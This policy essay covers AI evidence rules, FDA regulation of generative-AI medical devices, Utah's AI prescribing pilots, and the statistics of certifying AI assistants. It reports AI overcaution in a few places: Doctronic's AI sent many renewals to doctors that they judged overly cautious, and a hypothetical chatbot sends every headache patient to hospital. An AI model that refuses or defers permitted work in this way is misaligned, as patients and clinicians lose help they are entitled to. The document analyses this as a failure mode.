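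A witness at a January hearing wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines instead of making judges adapt wording meant for human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee's reporter objected that the same output would then face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

### Bellin's alternative: treat AI output as hearsay

Bellin would leave the expert rules unchanged and widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them, and his proposal would extend that rule to a program's output. The officer could no longer report ChatGPT's conclusion unless an exception to the hearsay rule applied. Bellin considers these exceptions surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad.

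Bellin's proposal has the advantage of using rules that every trial judge knows. However, several hearsay exceptions depend on circumstances in which people tend to be truthful, such as when they blurt something out in shock, which have no bearing on a program's error rate. The most flexible exception, Rule 807, requires "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness". To apply it to a facial recognition match, a judge would probably ask for the same validation studies as under Rule 707. The proposal would therefore change who has to justify an exception more than it would change the evidence the judge needs. It would still need a definition of AI.

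### Where the proposal stands

The committee held two hearings in January 2026. Several of the five witnesses at the first hearing raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). The second hearing drew the most extensive opposition so far, but Overley (2026) judged the criticism constructive in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*.

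On 7 May the committee decided not to send the rule forward. The redraft had changed so much that it would need a new round of public comment, and members first wanted advice from AI specialists and practising lawyers. The committee kept the revised rule under study, although Bellin's abstract says that the federal proposal did not survive its comment period.

The specialists and lawyers were due to meet the committee in Boston on 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary and how to write it. The symposium also covered a draft rule on deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images that a party presents as genuine. The two drafts address different problems, since a facial recognition match can be a genuine output and still be wrong. Press coverage focused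 largely on deepfakes. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta, and a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges had faced a deepfake challenge.

The committee's list of records on the U.S. Courts website has no minutes of the October meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cites the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

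The committee that supervises the evidence panel next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. Even if the panel revives Rule 707 and publishes it in summer 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 on the usual timetable. Until then, a judge who doubts the officer's facial recognition match can demand an expert, but no rule clearly requires one.

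## Generative AI as a medical device: testing competence instead of every output

Under the proposed Rule 707, a party offering AI output in court would usually need an expert to vouch for it. A doctor who uses AI is already an expert, and American law exempts some medical software from review if the doctor can check its advice. Generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to open-ended requests, fits this arrangement badly because it can give advice on almost anything, and patients can ask for it without a doctor.

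### When advice becomes a device

In 2016 Congress removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it reads that law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised in January. The law firm Covington lists the four conditions that exempt software must meet in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

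1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition resembles aviation's rule that a code generator needs no qualification if developers review all the code it writes. But aviation developers must do the review, whereas medical software only has to make one possible, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may never do it.

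The FDA makes some allowance for this by considering how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. For example, software can predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review, but software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours needs review (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The guidance does not specify where the cutoff lies between these two cases.

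The FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It still regards such software as a device, but it will not enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, though the guidance never mentions AI. Covington points out that the guidance therefore does not settle how a medical chatbot for doctors could meet the conditions.

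Suppose a chatbot reads a patient's 400-page record, recommends a drug and cites a treatment guideline. The doctor can confirm in a few minutes that the guideline supports the drug, but reading it will not reveal that the chatbot overlooked an allergy on page 212 of the record. Likewise, checking every citation in an AI-written brief does not show a lawyer which cases the AI left out.

Software that gives treatment advice directly to patients cannot use the exemption, because no professional reviews the advice. Yet general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which routinely answer medical questions, do not currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive. The agency regulates products by their intended use, and companies sell these assistants for general purposes. A general assistant can therefore answer a question about adjusting insulin doses without the clearance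 that an app sold for that purpose needs.

This leaves some of the most widely used sources of AI medical advice outside the review system. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

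### UpDoc: a chatbot around a dose calculator

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, chat or keypad, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. In June 2026 its maker, also called UpDoc, announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models (UpDoc, 2026). The company described a platform that adjusts medication, helps arrange laboratory tests and coordinates with the care team.

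The FDA had cleared the app on 23 December 2025 for a narrower task. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a healthcare provider chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the method of adjusting them, the blood sugar targets and the safety instructions. The software computes each dose from those settings. The summary covers only insulin for type 2 diabetes, and it mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model.

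A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes UpDoc as using a language model for conversations and a fixed algorithm to set doses. This may explain the conflict, if the department counts only devices in which generative AI does the medical work. The public documents support UpDoc's claim to have a cleared product, but they do not show that the FDA evaluated a language model.

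UpDoc reached the market through the equivalence route. Its predicate was d-Nav, a program that calculates a patient's next insulin dose from blood sugar readings and a provider's instructions. In the summary published with the clearance letter (FDA, 2025), the company presented voice and chat as additional ways to enter data into the same kind of calculator. The company tested the software, its security and whether patients and providers could use it safely, but did no clinical testing for the application.

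Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the narrow task is probably why UpDoc did not need the De Novo route for new kinds of device. If the language model had chosen the doses, d-Nav would have been a poor comparison and the FDA would probably have wanted much more evidence.

The design also limits the harm a conversation can do. If a patient reports a symptom not in the provider's plan, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. By default, it changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time.

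The language model can still pass the wrong facts to the calculator. Suppose a patient taking 20 units says her blood sugar is 118, which is within a typical target range of 80 to 130, and the app records 180. The algorithm may then raise the dose, correctly applying its rules to a false number. The default limit would keep the increase to 4 units, and averaging several readings would reduce the effect further.

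The FDA's public documents include no error rate for these conversations. If testers spoke 300 readings and the app recorded them all correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a patient who reported one reading a day would have three or four wrong entries a year.

UpDoc also has a change control plan that lets it add languages and new ways of entering data without another clearance, provided that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The FDA summary does not list replacing a language model among the kinds of change, so outsiders cannot tell what tests would follow if UpDoc or its supplier replaced one.

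### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about products that depend more heavily on generative AI. In the introduction, the agency explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The paper contains ideas and 26 questions for the public, so companies cannot yet treat any of it as a requirement.

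Developers usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's concern that generative AI's range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical." The agency is therefore considering whether to test a product's competence, meaning the skills its task requires. The medical profession assesses doctors in much the same way, since no examination could cover every patient they will meet.

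The amount of testing would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples of increasing independence: providing general information, giving advice that directs someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting without supervision.

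| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Tells a patient whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke |

A maker could not lower a product's rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to its instructions. The FDA is considering higher ratings for products that patients use directly, because patients are less able to judge the answers. It is also asking how to rate a chatbot that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

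Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate for each grade of severity, but the FDA's scheme has no numbers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises it for not specifying how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the three classes of device. The FDA's paper also does not explain which software counts as a device.

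UpDoc's risk would be hard to rate because the rating would depend on whether the FDA graded the whole product or only the part that uses generative AI. According to Innolitics, the FDA puts advice on adjusting long-acting insulin towards the high-risk end of the scale. UpDoc gives such advice, and its clearance involved no clinical testing, but its language model apparently only handles the conversation.

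### Examination and supervised practice

The FDA would test the finished product as patients or doctors use it. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, can behave differently once a developer adds instructions, databases and safety filters, so two products built on the same model would each need their own tests, even if the model itself had scored well.

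Testing would begin with benchmarking, in which a product works through large sets of prepared cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten skills in four groups:

| Group | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognises emergencies, stays within its task when users try to trick it, admits uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Follows current guidelines, asks useful questions, calculates doses, explains clearly |
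| Generalisability | Gives consistent answers to reworded questions, works across dialects and patient groups |
| Multi-step tasks | Plans safely, notices errors in other programs, waits for approval before irreversible steps |

Excessive caution can also count as a failure. A chatbot that sent every patient with a headache to hospital would not miss a stroke among them, but it would be no help in deciding who needed to go.

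The maker would set the method and the passing scores in advance, and the graders would be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Published question sets are risky because the model may have seen the answers in training. The paper does not rule out using a language model as the grader if it is independent too. However, AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so a grader from another company may still approve a wrong answer.

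After benchmarking would come clinical confirmation, to find problems that prepared cases miss. Innolitics lists five methods in increasing order of rigour and risk to patients:

- running the product on records of real patients
- running it unseen alongside normal care, known as shadow deployment
- having it talk to actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
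- conducting a prospective study, sometimes with patients assigned at random

Not every product would need a prospective study. The FDA asks how large these tests should be, which matters most for rare emergencies. By the rule of three, showing that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies requires about 300 emergencies without a miss. If one conversation in 200 involves an emergency, shadow deployment would need about 60,000 conversations to include that many. Actors could play 300 emergencies much sooner, but they would describe their symptoms more clearly than many frightened patients do.

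Open-ended answers also need a standard for comparison. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a product at that level could make care worse if it replaced one of them, but it could still help people who have no doctor.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds little new in the two stages, comparing them to the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks the paper that describes the stages omits the more basic question of how a maker should work out the passing score. The FDA similarly did not explain why the minimum sensitivity was 75% when it authorised IDx-DR.

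### Checking the product after release

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, which would benefit from faster clearances, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed for such trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. She adds that the agency might need new legal powers to make this one.

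Monitoring finds failures only after patients have encountered them. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and clinicians review 500 of the million answers a product gives each month. They will find a dangerous answer about once every two months, and in that time patients will receive about 2,000. Sampling is still much better than waiting for complaints, which did little to reveal the pulse oximeter's errors on dark skin. But it cannot replace testing before release when a single wrong answer could kill someone.

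The maker may also not know when its product has changed. When New Jersey's courts accepted a breath analyser, they specified the software version and allowed only the manufacturer to alter it. But many makers of generative AI devices will rent a model from another company, which can update it for all its customers at once. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates and suggests contracts and technical controls.

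A contract could require the supplier to give notice of model changes or to keep one version available. The maker could also rerun a fixed set of questions every night, as Innolitics has proposed since 2024. This would quickly reveal a large change, but if the score on 1,000 questions fell from 95% to 94%, the maker could not easily tell whether the model had become worse or the drop was due to chance.

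The FDA is also considering master files, which a model's developer would submit to the agency in confidence. A file might include the origin of the training data, known failures on medical tasks and a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the files that drug regulators hold on the ingredients of gel capsules, according to MedTech Dive. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe.

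Submitting a file would be voluntary, so the FDA asks what would motivate developers to do it. A developer that earns little from medical products has little reason to disclose its model's weaknesses. Hospitals would not see the confidential files, so they would still need test results for the finished product.

### Reactions to the paper

The public had until 19 October 2026 to comment. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies could face a patchwork of regulations. Elad Walach, who runs the medical AI company Aidoc, considered specific guidance helpful but not critical. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She holds vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but said in her experience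 they do not always do so.

Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and important guidance took years to follow. Meanwhile, it made policy through individual decisions and accepted the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027, so it may move faster this time.

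### Licensing software like a doctor

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) take the comparison with doctors further in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, arguing that clinical AI should be licensed because the present rules suit narrow tools from a single manufacturer. They were responding partly to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval, as some of Utah's pilot programs already do. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how their licensing system would work.

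An AI system would first take the equivalent of national board examinations, with a separate test for each skill. It would then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as a newly qualified doctor does during residency. Its licence would define its scope of practice, meaning which tasks it may do, for which patients, and with how much independence. For example, a system licensed to interpret chest X-rays could not prescribe antibiotics.

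Each hospital would decide which of the licensed tasks to allow, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a set standard. The system would retake updated tests every year. A board would investigate complaints and could order corrections, put the system on probation, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would record these actions.

The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence in lower-risk ones. This would give clinicians a reason to supervise carefully, but it would also make them answer for software they cannot inspect or repair. It could also reward a developer for keeping a doctor nominally in charge of a risky product. The maker of IDx-DR, by contrast, accepts liability itself.

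Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds the foundation model, another adapts it and a third supplies an extra tool. A board could order the maker of the licensed product to correct a fault that only the foundation model's developer can fix. A licence would give patients and hospitals someone to complain to, but the companies would still need to agree by contract who is responsible for each repair.

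State medical boards are used to investigating doctors. To investigate software, they would also need staff who could rerun the version a patient used, examine its records and test whether a correction had worked. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal digital licensing board. Alternatively, the FDA could handle examinations and state boards could handle discipline, with a federal body coordinating them. This division would spare developers from applying to 50 states, but every state board that disciplined AI would still need access to technical expertise.

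### What a human examination assumes

An examination tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know. Examiners can draw wider conclusions because human skills tend to go together. A doctor who can explain how kidney disease changes a drug dose can almost certainly convert grams to milligrams. A language model may answer the harder question and fail the easier one, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. Testers therefore have to check skills they would take for granted in a doctor.

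An AI product may also be running a different model days after it passes an examination, whereas a doctor's competence changes little in that time. With annual examinations, a new version could go untested for almost a year. A licence would have to name the version tested, and the board would have to decide which updates require another examination.

Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, so a patient who gets a second opinion will often find a doctor who does not share the first one's blind spot. But if 1,000 clinics use the same program, they all share its blind spots, and a patient who visits another clinic may get the same wrong answer.

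Software can be tested far more extensively than a doctor. A program can work through 3,000 simulated emergencies in a night before every update, and testers can keep replacing the questions. If it missed none, and the cases were independent and realistic, testers could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such emergencies was below 0.1%, which is more precise than any licensing examination's measure of a doctor's errors.

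Discipline transfers less well to software. The threat of losing a licence makes a doctor careful, but with software that threat can only influence the company behind it. When a board suspends a doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. Suspending a program used in 1,000 clinics would remove it from all of them on the same day, so a board might hesitate even with good evidence of a fault.

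## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes

Utah is already trying something like a residency for software, although it has no examination or licence for such programs. In January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there, with a doctor checking each renewal. In October, another company, Nolla Health, got permission for its AI to diagnose acne and write new prescriptions to treat it.

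### A waiver in exchange for reports

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Utah allows these trials through "regulatory mitigation agreements", each a temporary waiver for one company and one product. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates each agreement, and the agency that regulates the field must also sign it. The first term can last up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In return, the company accepts safety conditions and reports to the office every month. The office can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason. The office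 hopes to learn from the trials whether the legislature should change the rules for everyone.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows its safety plan. The promise also covers doctors whose names are used for the AI's renewals but who never deal with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance to the public that a licensed professional is responsible for every prescription and that the licensing standards for those professionals are "untouched". Injured patients can still sue, but the division has given up its usual power to discipline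 these doctors.

### How the AI renews a prescription

A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against records of filled prescriptions held by Surescripts, a network. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a renewal fits the clinical guidelines, the software can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

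The AI must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complicated, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

Doctronic limited the trial to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list excludes injections and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo later proposes requiring recent laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners or continues the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list.

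Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on treatment 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study. It also involved a different task from the Utah trial, which deals with long-term medication rather than the new complaints seen in urgent care.

### 250 of what?

The signed agreement loosens supervision in three phases. The last column applies the rule of three to each phase on its own.

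| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Highest error rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the sample |

The agreement set the first threshold at 250 patients, though some published accounts give it as 250 refills or 250 per drug class. The office has since changed the threshold and describes the old one as 250 prescriptions in total, which takes fewer patients to reach if some renew several drugs. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

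The new rule is an improvement. Under the old one, blood thinners could have left advance review after only ten renewals of their own, because 240 renewals of cholesterol and blood pressure tablets could have made up the rest of the required 250. Some of that problem may remain, because the agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. If the state's groups follow those classes, aspirin could still account for most of the 250.

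The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a required score.

### The first five months

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report them as percentages, without the number of cases, so nobody can calculate a confidence bound from those reports. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

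| AI's decision | Doctors' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Send to a doctor (28%) | Appropriate | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, which could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 approvals, so the share both would have approved is at most 91%.

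State officials reasonably answer that doctors disagree with one another too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. A stronger test would give the same cases to two doctors who had not seen the AI's recommendation, which would also guard against automation bias.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because the doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had collected. If a patient didn't mention her new kidney disease and the AI never asked, the doctor and the AI could agree on the same wrong renewal. Surescripts would not reveal the problem, because it records what pharmacies dispensed and doesn't reliably include diagnoses or laboratory results. The office considered requiring either a video visit with a doctor or access to the patient's full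 medical records for renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and record why they refuse, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's work, and the company supplied severity ratings for cases in which they disagreed with it. These ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevented the AI from supplying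 controlled substances.

The state has also started an outside evaluation, but its slides for the board include no findings. Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one seven months after the launch. The first term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

### What 250 clean cases would prove

If doctors reviewed 250 renewals of blood thinners and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1.2%, or 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. If one in 20 of those errors led to serious bleeding, 60 people would be badly hurt. Doctors would probably see no such injury in a trial of 250 patients, since even at that error rate the expected numbers are about three wrong renewals and 0.15 serious bleeds.

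The same error rate might be acceptable for an allergy tablet, because the usual harm would be a few weeks of useless pills. Aviation regulators demand lower failure rates where a failure would do more harm. Utah, however, requires 250 prescriptions for every group of drugs, so it asks for no more evidence about blood thinners than about antihistamines. The office did propose extra safeguards for riskier drugs in its May memo. Patients on apixaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state also removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

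Repeat customers weaken the evidence further, because renewals for one patient involve the same medical history and so are not independent cases. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third drug.

If there were no errors among all 1,250 patients in phase two, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.24%. But doctors would find any mistake only after the prescription had gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, doctors who checked 5% of renewals would see only about one in 20 of the wrong ones.

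The software may also change during the trial. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found many of its referrals overly cautious. A less cautious version would probably make more wrong renewals, but patients or prescriptions count toward each phase regardless of which version handled them.

### The medical board's objection

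On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Without that reassessment, they wrote, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

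The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also complained that the 11 board members who signed the letter had bypassed the rules on open meetings. The doctor's approval is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three, when patients will get pills before a doctor reviews the renewal. The American College of Physicians aimed its criticism at those later phases, opposing any system that lets AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

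Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Health Affairs Forefront), calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". According to TechTarget, Bressman, who also co-wrote the proposal to license clinical AI, wants common standards for judging when such a system is ready to practise. Utah has negotiated with each company separately, so the standards differ between companies. In the state's defence, nobody yet knows which tests predict safe prescribing, and supervised trials are one way to find out. The state's slides list a licence with a "digital residency" among four long-term models it is considering.

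TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals in the trial.

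### The case for continuing

The office's best argument is that holding Doctronic to the standard of a careful doctor with a complete record would demand more than many patients get now when they renew a prescription. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

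The office admits that this comparison is incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Past records also matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, who are the patients Doctronic serves.

Doing nothing also causes harm. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but he includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals won't help them. The trial could show how many people faster renewals do help. About three months in, the office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as service in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

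### Nolla Health and new prescriptions

Nolla's AI has a harder task, because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. The state compensated by allowing only mild drugs, so a mistake will usually do less damage than wrongly renewing a blood thinner. The AI may prescribe treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but nothing taken by mouth. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

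*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The office describes its trials of new prescriptions somewhat differently. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. The company can apply for weekly reviews after the fact once doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, across "hundreds of cases". Later, the doctors audit at least 10% of cases each month. If there is a serious injury or system failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing everything.

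Some of these terms are clearly stricter than those in Doctronic's first agreement. They include a pass mark, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The office also says outside evaluators will now vet new proposals.

The samples are still small. Even if the first 100 patients produced no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. If doctors disagreed with the AI in five of those cases, it would just meet the 95% agreement mark, but the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%.

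How strict the rule about hard stops is depends on how many patients should trigger one. If 300 patients include 15 who are pregnant and the AI correctly refuses all 15, it could still miss as many as 18% of pregnancies in later patients. Testing the AI on simulated patients who mention a pregnancy in different ways, or only when asked, would give Nolla a better estimate before it treats anyone.

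## What a certificate for an AI assistant would have to contain

Utah negotiated different terms with Doctronic and Nolla Health, and a hospital in another state could not learn from either agreement how often the company's AI makes a dangerous mistake. A certificate could give every buyer that information in the same form.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers drug-dosing questions in hospitals. A nurse asks how much of an antibiotic to give a patient with weak kidneys. The assistant reads the patient's record, consults a drug database and replies with a dose. The hospital wants its staff to rely on the answer, so no pharmacist will check it first.

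### Nine items

1. The task and the users. The certificate might cover 400 listed drugs for adult inpatients, with questions from nurses and doctors. The FDA limited IDx-DR in a similar way, to adults with diabetes and one camera model. The assistant should decline a question about a newborn.

2. The exact version of the whole product, including the language model, the company's instructions to it, the drug database and the software that reads patient records. New Jersey accepted the Alcotest only with a specified version of its software. A new database can change a dose even if the model stays the same.

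3. Definitions of errors, graded by severity as in aviation. Graders need a rule they can apply, such as "more than twice the correct dose of a drug that can kill".

4. Test cases that neither the developer nor the model has seen, with answers established by other people. IDx-DR's trial used readers at an independent centre. Answer keys need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

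5. Results for each group of patients, because the pulse oximeter's average error hid its larger errors on dark skin.

6. A threshold and the reasons for it. The published documents on IDx-DR don't explain why 75% sensitivity was enough.

7. A plan for monitoring the product in use, and a person who reads the results. Minnesota's breath analysers recorded a control result with every test, and for months nobody noticed that the target was wrong.

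8. Events that require a new test or end the certificate. Under Nolla's terms in Utah, a serious injury sends doctors back to reviewing every prescription.

9. A certifier that the developer does not control. New Jersey's calibration procedure included an outside thermometer because Draeger's own probes could all share one error.

### How many cases the test needs

The certifier might set these limits, each at 95% confidence:

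| Severity | Example | Highest acceptable rate | Errors allowed in 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Moderate | A dose too weak to work | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Minor | The right dose with a wrong page reference | 1 in 20 | About 130 |

The limit on serious errors determines the size of the test. A test for minor errors alone would need very few cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs that learn by trial and error, calculates that 45 trials without a failure show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. One failure raises the number of trials needed to 77, and two raise it to 105.

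A good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no serious errors. If its true serious error rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it has a 26% chance of making at least one such error in 3,000 cases. A test of about 4,750 cases that allows one serious error gives the same confidence and would fail this assistant only about 8% of the time. The certifier has to choose between the two designs before seeing any results.

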